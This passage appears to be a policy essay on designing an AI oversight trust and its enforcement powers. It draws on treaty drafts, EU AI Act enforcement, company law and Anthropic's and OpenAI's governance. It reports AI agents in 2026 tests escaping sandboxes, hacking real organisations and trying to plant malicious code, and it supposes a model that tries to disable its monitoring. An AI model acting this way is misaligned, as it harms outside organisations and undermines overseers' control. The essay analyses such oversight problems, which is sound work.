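| Who verifies? | Inspectors from the agency, whose Technical Secretariat chooses the methods, with help from states' intelligence | The member states, whose work a Coalition Technical Body coordinates |
| Who can order a pause in training? | The agency | The Coalition Technical Body, unless a council member vetoes the order |
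| Who enforces? | Member states | Member states |

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would also have permanent seats on the treaty's Executive Council, but no veto. Eight of the Executive Council's fifteen members could therefore send inspectors to an American or Chinese data centre over the host's objection. The host would have to let them in within 24 hours, though it could still reject individual inspectors. The treaty would initially limit such inspections to 20 a year in each country.

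The effect of the veto in the MIRI draft changes once a run starts. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP can begin, on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing, so either side can block it by refusing to sign. Once the run is under way, the veto favours the developer. If the technical body orders a pause because a model shows worrying abilities, the draft's general veto would let the developer's own government cancel the order. The draft would be safer if a pause stood until both governments agreed to lift it.

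The treaty would let its agency order a pause too, and would require owners to switch off chips whose use the agency can't verify. Neither draft gives its agency troops. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that methods for detecting secret violations don't prevent open ones. They rely on member states to respond to open violations, starting with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. Member states could then disrupt the work by other means.

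If Anyone Builds It describes these other means. When there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the treaty, a member state may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on hardware. These actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The state must publicly explain what it is attacking and when it will stop, and must stop once the agency certifies that the dangerous work has ended.

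The Executive Council may recommend a Protective Action, but a state can act without waiting for a recommendation, and the council reviews the action afterwards. In Hamilton's scheme the executive enforces a judgment that the court has already made, whereas under the treaty a state could bomb a data centre on its own reading of the evidence. If the council later found the attack unjustified, it could call for sanctions, which powerful states could probably ignore. The drafters allow states to act first because waiting for a vote could be fatal if superintelligence were days away. Still, a majority vote within 24 hours, which the treaty already uses when members can't agree on urgent technical changes, would keep most of the speed and let the council decide before a state acts.

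### Wide membership and strong inspections

The two drafts also differ in how many states take part in decisions, and a small study of arms control suggests that this affects how much inspection is achievable. A team at a hackathon on AI safety took 128 historical agreements from a database kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre, a Swedish research centre on nuclear disarmament. They coded each agreement on three dimensions:

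- access, meaning the authority to see and inspect
- recourse, meaning the ability to challenge a finding
- burden, meaning the weight of reporting and compliance

Most of the agreements had no strong verification. Those that allowed more access also tended to impose heavier burdens, but recourse did not increase as much. Two-party agreements had stronger inspection powers and heavier duties than agreements with many parties, which provided for more consultation.

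The study shows a pattern but not its cause. Two rivals with thousands of warheads have a special reason to inspect each other, and might have done so even if other countries had joined the treaty. The coding also records only whether a mechanism exists on paper, not whether anyone uses it or which states it burdens. For example, the Non-Proliferation Treaty looks fairly mild judging by its coded mechanisms, even though it puts most of the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons.

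The Chemical Weapons Convention doesn't fit the pattern well. *If Anyone Builds It* puts the number of parties at 193. The convention's strongest inspection power lets any party demand a short-notice inspection of another, but by 2025 no state had ever used it.

The MIRI draft resembles the two-party agreements in placing each side's inspectors at the other's facilities. The treaty is meant to combine near-universal membership with continuous inspection, which few agreements have managed. The study suggests that negotiators who had to give something up would probably give up the inspections. An oversight trust for one company has the advantage of needing only that company's signature. It should take more care over recourse, which the four-organ trust provides through its review panel.

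### A regulator that can fine

The European Commission has powers over AI developers that no private trust could give itself. Its AI Office supervises the providers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

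If someone refuses a trust's order, the trust has to persuade a court to act. The European Commission, by contrast, has the power of legal compulsion, because its fines stand unless the company persuades a court to annul them. But it too relies on others for physical force, since under the EU treaties national authorities collect unpaid fines for it.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August (on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). One set covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. As Mondaq explains, providers risk fines for incorrect, incomplete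 or misleading information, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers aren't good enough.

On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other companies, asking how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports but that she lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her officials had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. The threat of a fine can make a company hand over what it knows, but somebody has to inspect its systems to find out what it doesn't know.

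In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers ask the EU to develop that ability. They argue that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the Commission to be ready to move from questions to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. By early December the Commission hadn't publicly done any of these, though it was planning to open proceedings against both companies that month, according to a Bloomberg News report relayed by Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026).

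The companies may have a defence. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, and that some argue it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, replied that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico expects this interpretation to lead to litigation. A trust would have much weaker penalties than the Commission, but it could avoid this dispute because its contract with the developer can cover internal models from the first day of training.

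### When a developer refuses to stop

Suppose the developer is training a model with 5 × 10^26 operations on a cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second, so the run takes about 58 days. Assume also that the charter covers training as well as release. On day 20, the inspectors report that an intermediate version has broken out of its test network, and the council orders a pause. The developer says that the inspectors have misread the logs and that a rival is close behind, and it continues training.

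The trust's opponents would say this was predictable, since a body without force can only complain. The trust has 38 days before the model is finished. After that, it might still prevent the release, but the developer would have a dangerous file that someone could copy or steal.

The council would start by asking the secretariat to go to court. If the contract clearly gives the council a right to order a pause, a judge might grant a temporary order within days, and executives who ignored it could be punished for contempt. But the judge would have to understand the evidence, and the developer's lawyers would argue that a pause would cause irreparable harm. If the judge wanted a full hearing with experts, the 38 days could easily run out.

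A fine would be slower and might not deter the developer at all. Let E be what the developer earns per day from the finished model, d the number of days of delay it avoids by refusing, P the penalty and p the chance of having to pay it. Refusing pays when

dE > pP.

For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, a fine of 3% is $1.5 billion. If a release earns $10 million a day, as assumed earlier, the fine equals 150 days of earnings. A developer that expected the pause to last six months would save money by refusing, even if it was certain to be fined. If it thought the chance of a fine was one half, it would expect to save money by refusing any pause longer than 75 days.

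**Penalties that others apply automatically** can be much faster. Before training starts, the developer could deposit $2 billion with a bank, which would have to pay it to a charity if the council certified that the developer had defied an order. The developer's cloud company could agree to cut off its service when it receives the same certificate. Neither company would have to make a new decision, so both penalties could take effect within a day or two.

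The bank is more reliable than the cloud company, because it loses nothing by paying out. The cloud company would be cutting off one of its largest customers, so it might look for reasons to question the certificate. If the developer owns its data centre, there may be no cloud company to ask. There is also a problem of principle, because a council whose signature costs the developer $2 billion has something close to a power to fine. The certificate should therefore require a second signature, for example from the review panel after a hearing within 48 hours.

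Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, UN sanctions would return automatically 30 days after a formal complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a permanent member couldn't protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, and inspectors were still shut out of the bombed sites fourteen months later. The automatic clause couldn't make unwilling states apply the sanctions or make Iran admit the inspectors.

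**Licences that lapse** can make training illegal without anyone having to act. Suppose the law requires a licence for large training runs, each licence lasts 30 days, and the regulator can renew it only if the council certifies that the developer is not defying an order. A developer that refused to pause on day 20 would be training illegally from day 30. Its banks, suppliers and engineers might be willing to stay neutral in a dispute with a trust, but fewer of them would want to take part in an offence. A prosecutor would still have to act against a developer that continued without them.

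Only a state can create such a licence, and because the licence treats silence as refusal, a slow council can halt a harmless run. *If Anyone Builds It* proposes the opposite default, under which 30 days' silence from the agency counts as approval, though the agency can extend the period. If the licence for a model already in public use lapses, the developer should probably be barred from taking on new customers but allowed to keep serving the hospitals that rely on the model.

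**Public findings that trigger state action** are the IAEA's method, and the slowest of the three if states can choose whether to respond. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Commission was preparing to open proceedings in December. Those five months are far longer than 38 days, though the comparison is a little unfair because the Commission's powers began only in August. A law could shorten the wait by requiring a regulator to rule within a week of the council's finding. The finding would also reach employees and investors at once, and some of them might pressure the developer before the regulator did.

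Some developers now say that voluntary arrangements aren't enough. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. His argument supports the trust's critics, although a company that already takes precautions also has a commercial reason to want them imposed on its rivals.

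These remedies all fail if the government wants the training to continue, perhaps because its army is waiting for the model. The trust would then be in the Supreme Court's position in 1832, with a ruling and no means to enforce it. Having its own guards wouldn't help, because the police would oppose them. If the government supports the trust, the police can enforce its decisions instead. Guards would matter mainly when the government was neutral but slow, and founders can shorten that delay with a deposit, a short licence and a court that has agreed in advance to hear the case quickly.

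If even a few days would be too long, a remote switch is the only one of these means fast enough. Five parties, including the trust and a judge, could share control of it, with any three together able to stop the run. The trust would then need to convince two of the others that the inspectors had read the logs correctly, which might take an afternoon.

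## Dealings with the outside world

A trust that relies on courts, banks and cloud companies to enforce its decisions has to deal with them, so its founders can't forbid external action altogether. They have to choose which external acts to allow, and the choice depends largely on how many people an act affects without their agreement.

### Which acts the trust needs

The table applies the necessity test to eight kinds of act, roughly from the narrowest reach to the widest.

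| Act | Whom it affects | Does the four-organ trust need it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hire staff and lawyers | People who have agreed to the work | Yes, for listed jobs |
| Publish findings | The developer, its investors and its customers | Yes, for the council's decisions and its reasons |
| Warn an authority | The developer, if the authority investigates | Yes, to authorities that the charter names |
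| Sue | The developer, if a court makes an order | Yes, to enforce the council's decisions |
| Invest | Companies whose shares the trust buys | Only to keep its reserve safe |
| Lobby | Everyone whom a new law would bind | No, but it may answer a legislature's questions |
| Make agreements with states | Citizens and other states, who had no say | Only to send findings or borrow machines |
| Run software on outside systems | Strangers who may never learn of it | No |

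A trust that couldn't hire a lawyer would be unable to sue and would negotiate badly. The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on its agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI before METR assessed the risks of their models. Without lawyers, METR would probably have had to accept whatever terms the companies drafted.

The four-organ trust so far has no right to publish, which is a gap. Employees, investors and customers can react to the council's refusal only if they know about it. If the council has to keep quiet, the developer can tell customers that paperwork is delaying a release.

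The trust needs a reserve to pay salaries in a bad year, but bank deposits and short-term government bonds are enough for that. If it bought the developer's shares, each refusal could cost it money, and shares in a rival would give it a reason to refuse too often. An ordinary American index fund has some of the same problem, because large technology companies make up so much of it.

The trust tests models and decides on releases under its contract with the developer, and it doesn't need to lobby to do either. Answering questions is different, because legislators would be worse informed if the people who run the tests couldn't talk to them. METR's president spoke to a US Senate subcommittee at its invitation, as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) records, and METR also gives technical help to the European AI Office.

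Agreements with states can be useful too. The UK government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, all of which include commitments to work with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to the institute. A private trust might want an agreement that lets it borrow a government's machines. But the government could ask for something in return, such as the trust's silence about models the government's army uses. The charter should therefore require the trust to publish every agreement and forbid it from promising silence to anyone.

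A closed list of permitted acts works better than a total ban or a general authority with a few exceptions. A total ban would leave the trust unable to rent an office. A general authority would allow anything the founders failed to imagine, and software will probably be able to do many such things. Under a closed list, an omission by the founders usually leaves the trust with too little power, and it can then ask for more.

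The list should also cover minor acts that are necessary for a listed act. For example, if the secretariat may hire a lawyer, it may also pay the lawyer and hand over the file. This implied power is small and tied to an express one, as Judge Hackworth wanted implied powers to be for the United Nations.

### When the trust exceeds its powers

The oldest tool for limiting what an organisation may do is the objects clause, the part of a company's constitution that states its purposes. An act outside those purposes is *ultra vires*, Latin for "beyond the powers". In 1875 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, considered a contract in which a maker of railway carriages had agreed to finance a railway in Belgium. The judges held that the contract was void because the company's objects didn't cover it, so the builder on the other side lost his claim. They also held that even a unanimous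 shareholder vote couldn't have made the contract valid.

The rule against acting ultra vires, or beyond a company's powers, was hard on outsiders, who had to read a company's constitution before they could safely trade with it. Companies responded by writing objects clauses that covered almost every business, so the clauses stopped limiting much. Legislators also gave companies more powers over time. Courts once treated a company's gifts to charity as ultra vires, according to Open Casebook, but American companies may now make them.

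Modern company law mostly gives companies broad powers by default. Delaware Code's *Specific powers* (2012) gives every corporation a long list of powers, including to sue and to acquire and lease property. A British company's objects are unlimited unless its own articles restrict them. An oversight trust set up as an ordinary company therefore starts with close to general authority, and its founders have to remove any powers they don't want it to have.

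The founders of an AI oversight trust should limit its outside dealings with a list of powers as well as an objects clause, because renting a data centre might well serve the object of "keeping dangerous models from release" and so be allowed by an objects clause alone. They should also state that the list is complete, rather than leave this to implication. Gateley's *A company's powers* gives the example of a clause allowing a company to guarantee debts for one specific purpose, which "may impliedly restrict" other guarantees.

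Suppose the secretariat leases a data centre for $40 million from a cloud company that doesn't know the trust's charter forbids it. Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, the lease still binds the trust. Nobody can challenge the lease on the ground that the trust's constitution left it without the capacity to sign. The Act also protects outsiders who deal with a company in good faith, which the law presumes unless somebody proves otherwise. They needn't check for limits on the directors' powers, and even knowing that the directors are exceeding those powers isn't, by itself, bad faith.

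The protection is weaker if the trust is a charity. An outsider who knows that it's a charity can rely on the lease only by paying or charging a full price and not knowing that the act was unauthorised. A charity can therefore protect itself to some extent by sending its list of powers to every large cloud company. An ordinary company gets much less from doing so. (The law also gives less protection to insiders, such as a trustee who owns the cloud company.)

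The lease would also be valid in Delaware, but the Delaware Code's *Effect of lack of corporate capacity or power; ultra vires* (2012) lets a stockholder ask a court to stop it. If the cloud company had spent $3 million on preparations and expected a profit of $8 million, the court could cancel the lease and award compensation for the $3 million, but not for the lost profit. The Code also lets the corporation sue the officers responsible, and the state's attorney general ask a court to stop the unauthorised business or dissolve the corporation.

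An act that exceeds an organization's powers may stand if no one asks a court to stop it in time. In a Delaware case discussed on Widener Law's blog, a merger violated a company's charter but stood because the stockholder who complained hadn't asked the court to stop it. The claim against the directors could still go ahead. An oversight trust may have no stockholders to make such a request. For nonprofit corporations, the *Ultra vires* section of the Colorado Revised Statutes lets directors and voting members seek an order stopping an act, and provides a separate action for the attorney general.

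The rules on unauthorised contracts mostly determine who pays afterwards. Practical barriers are often more useful. For example, a bank account can require an outside accountant's signature for large payments. A judge can cancel a lease, but the rules are even weaker against acts that can't be undone, such as a break-in or the public disclosure of a trade secret.

### Tests that reached real systems

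In 2026, several evaluators' software broke the limits without anyone deciding it should. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of the test. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run. These counts imply that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 Sol runs.

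In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow". It ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, notified the software platform GitHub and others affected, and planned an independent review by METR.

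AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't escape from anything. The tests run by Irregular, a private firm that evaluates models for developers, were supposed to have no internet access. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber test runs and found three in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. OpenAI disclosed a similar problem in Irregular's tests.

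In August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems during a test by Irregular, and it promised a full account (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned in a letter how Meta authorises reduced safeguards during tests.

Google's case happened earlier, in May, when its Gemini model entered the systems of three companies. Google says the model stopped by itself each time (ETV Bharat, *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test*, 2026). Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July and says it has fixed all the known issues. Google made sure the three companies knew but saw no need to tell the public (Eastern Eye, *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*). The press reported the story in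 September. By then, Google was one of the few big AI developers that hadn't disclosed such a lapse, according to Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

About one in twelve of AISI's runs went wrong, compared with one in 47,000 of Anthropic's. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because AISI's comes from a single difficult exercise and Anthropic's covers many tests. The gap is still large enough to suggest that sealed networks help. But an inspectorate that ran each of its forty tests a thousand times would do 40,000 runs per model. Even at Anthropic's rate, it would expect 0.85 incidents per model, with about a 57% chance of at least one if the runs were independent.

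A charter that restricts only what the trust decides to do would not cover any of these cases. The charter should treat anything the trust's software does as an act of the trust, even when a contractor runs the test. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes sensible precautions: tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring of tests, and a review of how AISI designs them. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risk of open internet access as models improved. A charter could address this by making every permission to connect a test to the internet expire after three months unless someone outside the inspectorate renews it.

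The closed list also needs to include contacting third parties affected by a test, which founders might easily forget. Otherwise, the inspectors would need an amendment before they could warn a company that their software had broken into its systems.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its work about nine weeks later. The four-organ trust's inspectors have six weeks to report, so a similar pause would leave the council with no report. The charter should name a substitute tester or extend the deadline. Any penalties should be mainly for hiding an incident rather than having one, because inspectors who feared punishment for every accident would avoid the hardest tests.

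### Warning the public

Suppose the inspectors find that a model the developer uses only internally has repeatedly tried to disable its monitoring. The developer's safety report doesn't mention this. The developer says the test results are confidential, and the council suspects the regulator is protecting the developer because the army wants the model.

**A duty of silence** on inspectors gives the developer the least reason to keep them out. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under nondisclosure agreements and had no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. That was reasonable for an informal pilot, but for an oversight trust it fails in the case that matters, because a developer that is hiding a danger will insist on silence.

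**Disclosure to a named authority** keeps trade secrets from rivals and gives the finding to someone with legal powers, but its value depends on the authority. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such arrangement. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce calls the committee independent, but it is part of the foundation's board. The public would learn nothing of the findings about internal models unless that committee acted.

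**A right to publish after a delay** is the only one of the three that still works when the authority is compromised. In a well-known example from software security, Google's Project Zero team normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. This gives the company time to repair the problem and sets a deadline even if the company is dishonest.

The trust might be wrong, though, and the authority's inaction is some evidence that it is. Suppose the council is 80% sure that the danger is real. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the regulator is compromised and would do nothing. An honest regulator would act on a real danger nine times in ten and never on a false one. If the danger is real, the chance of inaction is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. If the danger isn't real, inaction is certain. After the regulator does nothing, the council's confidence should therefore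 fall to

(0.8 × 0.28) / (0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2 × 1) = 53%.

If the council had thought there was a 50% chance that the regulator was compromised, its confidence would fall only to 69%. A council that treats silence as proof of a cover-up is reasoning badly. The regulator should have to give reasons, because a good explanation might show the council its mistake, and a refusal to explain would suggest that something is wrong.

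A workable rule would combine disclosure and delay:

1. The council sends the finding to two named authorities, such as a regulator and a committee of the legislature, and gives the developer a copy.
2. The developer has a week to request redactions of details that would help an attacker or a competitor.
3. If neither authority acts or gives reasons within 30 days, the council may publish its conclusion and the remaining evidence, provided that the review panel agrees.
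4. The developer can ask a court to prevent publication, but if the court doesn't do so in time, publication goes ahead.

If each authority had an independent 20% chance of being compromised, the chance that both were compromised would be only 4%. Two bodies under the same government are unlikely to be that independent, so a legislative committee is a better second choice than another ministry. For an immediate danger, the charter could cut the 30 days to two.

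Some developers have already accepted parts of this. Under Apollo Research's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI can't demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. The companies in METR's pilot had no right to approve its industry-wide report, which METR calls a "meaningful improvement". Apollo has the right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions, which helps readers a little, but they can't tell from the explanation whether the missing material describes a trade secret or a danger.

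The trust's contract has to give it the right to publish before the inspectors see anything. Otherwise a trustee who followed the four steps could be liable for breach of confidence. Inspectors would still have to protect confidential information at other times. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, which also limit how many people know any one secret. If the state is so compromised that judges block every warning and police arrest the trustees, no charter clause will help much, though a lawyer in another country could hold a copy of the finding.

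### Allies outside the developer

Some people would give an overseer much more freedom than this, arguing that if it can't lobby, raise money widely or form alliances, it will depend on the company it oversees. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, reported on the Hugging Face attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. A commenter on the report wrote that the investigators' access to future incidents was "entirely dependent on OpenAI's goodwill", and wanted access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents and has a legal right to evidence.

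The worry is reasonable, and it resembles the majority's worry about United Nations agents in the 1949 case. But the trust can hold a right to evidence without any general authority to act elsewhere, because that right is a power over the developer. The founders can also arrange many of the alliances in advance by naming the authorities that receive warnings, letting the trust accept money from people with no stake in AI companies, and finding several parties to lend it machines.

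Wider authority would create another kind of dependence. A trust that lobbied for a law would need politicians' support and might soften a finding to keep it. A rival developer might offer to back its campaign. The trust would also have something valuable to trade, since its council can delay a release.

Because its list of powers is closed, the trust cannot campaign for access that the founders failed to secure. If developers refuse access and the law doesn't require it, the trust can do little to change the refusal or the law. It could publish a yearly list of the powers it lacks, explain them to any legislature that asks, and leave lobbying to groups that hold no veto.

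## What existing oversight bodies can and cannot do

The four-organ trust is invented, but three real bodies hold some of the same powers. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of that company's directors. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business. The Oversight Board rules on what people may post on Meta's social networks. None of them is known to have its own data centre, and none has guards. Two of them have openly disagreed with the company they oversee.

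### Anthropic's trust and its single share

Anthropic's trust has power because it owns a single Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company's public offering, this share lets the trust elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the authorised seats on the board. It gives the trust no economic rights and no vote on the matters that stockholders generally decide.

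The trust acquired this majority gradually. In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as an experiment and said that the trust's share of the board would grow at certain dates and funding milestones, reaching a majority within four years. The company expected the trustees to deal with extreme events and stay out of day-to-day decisions and ordinary commercial strategy.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board as it stood in early October, before the share sale. The trust had filled three of its four seats on the seven-seat board, with Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president, and investors had elected the remaining director.

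With all four seats filled, the trust's directors could outvote the others four to three. With one seat vacant, each side had three votes, and under the rules that loops describes, the chief executive breaks ties. The trustees may simply have been looking for a good candidate, but they had no majority while they looked. A charter could prevent this by setting a deadline for filling each seat and naming a temporary replacement until then.

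### Who the trustees are and what they hear

The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, so a decision that halved the company's value would cost them nothing. Anthropic's directors chose the first five after a year-long search, and the trustees have since elected their own successors to one-year terms. These short terms make it easy to replace a trustee who has lost interest, but also one who annoys the others.

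The trust's membership has moved away from AI research. The first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* named three trustees in October 2026: Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This shift is a problem only if the trustees can't get good technical advice from outside Anthropic.

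The Class T share also entitles the trust to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Notice is weaker than a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but Anthropic's 2023 account mentions only notice, and the description of the Class T share at the front of the S-1 includes no veto. The article may mean that directors elected by the trust could vote a decision down.

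Notice can still be useful if it comes early enough for the trust to act. Suppose Anthropic had to tell the trust ten days before selling a large part of its business, and the trust could replace its directors in five. Before the board voted, the trustees could install directors who would oppose the sale. With only a day's notice, they could do little except object. A founder who wants notice to be useful should therefore make the notice period longer than the trust needs to use its other powers.

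The trust's role on AI risks is mainly to read and comment. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy required the company's leaders, before releasing a model, to send the trust their decision and the underlying report on the model's dangerous capabilities. It also required them to consult the trust about changes to the policy. According to CNA, the trust still advises the leadership on major decisions involving AI risks. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the company's assessment of its own progress, closes with a commentary from the trust. None of these arrangements requires Anthropic to wait for the trustees' approval.

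### Whether the trust could remove the chief executive

The trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit explains. It would have to persuade the directors it elected to do so, or replace them with people who would. Directors owe their duties to the company, so the trust can't tell them how to vote.

If the other three directors supported Amodei, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. If each independently had a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all four would is 0.9^4, or about 66%. If the vote failed, the trustees could replace anyone who had refused and try again, but by then everyone would know what they were attempting.

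Anthropic created a single Class F share for a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders. The share has no economic rights but carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share. If a simple majority of the founders is enough, four people control most of the votes on general matters, however many shares the public buys.

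The founders also gained some influence over one of the trust's four board appointments. A board committee they control can help overrule that appointment, according to the Indian newspaper DT Next. The founders can therefore fill three of the board's seven seats and the trust can freely fill three, while both have a say over the last. If the two sides disagreed about something as serious as the chief executive, the director in that last seat would have the deciding vote.

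Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who has studied the structure, told DT Next in November 2026 that the changes "watered down" the trust's authority but don't "fundamentally change the governance of the company". Both points seem right for ordinary business, since the founders already ran Anthropic and the trust can still remove directors who neglect the company's mission. But such a trust exists mostly for the rare dispute that the two sides can't resolve, and it has lost more of its power there than elsewhere.

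A founders' majority protects the company from outside investors, who the founders' defenders could argue are the greater danger to the mission. thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so on his reading the trustees will later restrain the founders' successors. But the arrangement gives much less protection against the founders themselves, who are in charge of the AI systems. Glenn Davis, who directs an association of American pension funds and other institutional investors, told DT Next that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves".

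Nasdaq does not require Anthropic to have a majority of independent directors, because the founders hold more than half of the votes and the exchange exempts such "controlled companies" from that rule. The directors the trust chooses are therefore the main independent check on the board, and Nasdaq's rules would not provide a substitute if the trust chose badly.

### Whether the trust is powerless

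*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, made the harshest criticism in 2024. It argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown publicly that the trust could do anything the stockholders disliked.

Later evidence resolves some of this. The trust has elected directors, so its main power is real, and Anthropic is legally responsible for how it describes that power in its S-1. loops read Anthropic's certificate of incorporation (its founding charter) as it stood before the share sale and found no provision that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent.

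The agreement that governs the trust wasn't public, and loops concluded that it must contain any means of dismantling the trust. Anthropic has said that large enough majorities of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. thezvi reads the S-1 as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The employees vote through another special class of share, and he notes that their votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. This is an odd but fairly sensible way to give votes to people with less to gain from them.

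The trust can change who sits on the board, which gives directors some reason to listen to it, so "powerless" is too strong. But the 2024 post was right that no outsider has seen the trust force Anthropic to do something expensive. The trustees may have done so quietly, or they may never have needed to.

The size of the company will make such a dispute harder. DT Next reported that Anthropic expected to sell about $65 billion of shares at a valuation above $1.4 trillion. If the trust's directors delayed a model and the share price fell by 1%, shareholders would lose about $14 billion. The prospectus warns them that the mission may lead Anthropic to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit. But Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at the company, told DT Next that few of the investment managers who called him before the sale had asked about Anthropic's governance, so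 some shareholders may not expect the trust's decisions to lose them money.

The trust's purpose gives its directors little guidance in a dispute like this. Like Anthropic's, it is to see that people build and look after advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity is better off in the long run. This is a broad aim rather than a specific task, and experts told Boston 25 News, in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society. The breadth does limited harm because the trust has only a short list of powers, which its purpose can't extend. But directors could release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one and plausibly claim to be serving humanity in either case.

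### OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive

Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the company outright and could dismiss the chief executive at any time. Most of its directors had no shares in the business.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman. They said in a public statement that he had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the public did.

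The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She soon supported Altman's return, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. By the following Wednesday Altman was back as chief executive, and only one of the directors who had dismissed him remained on the board.

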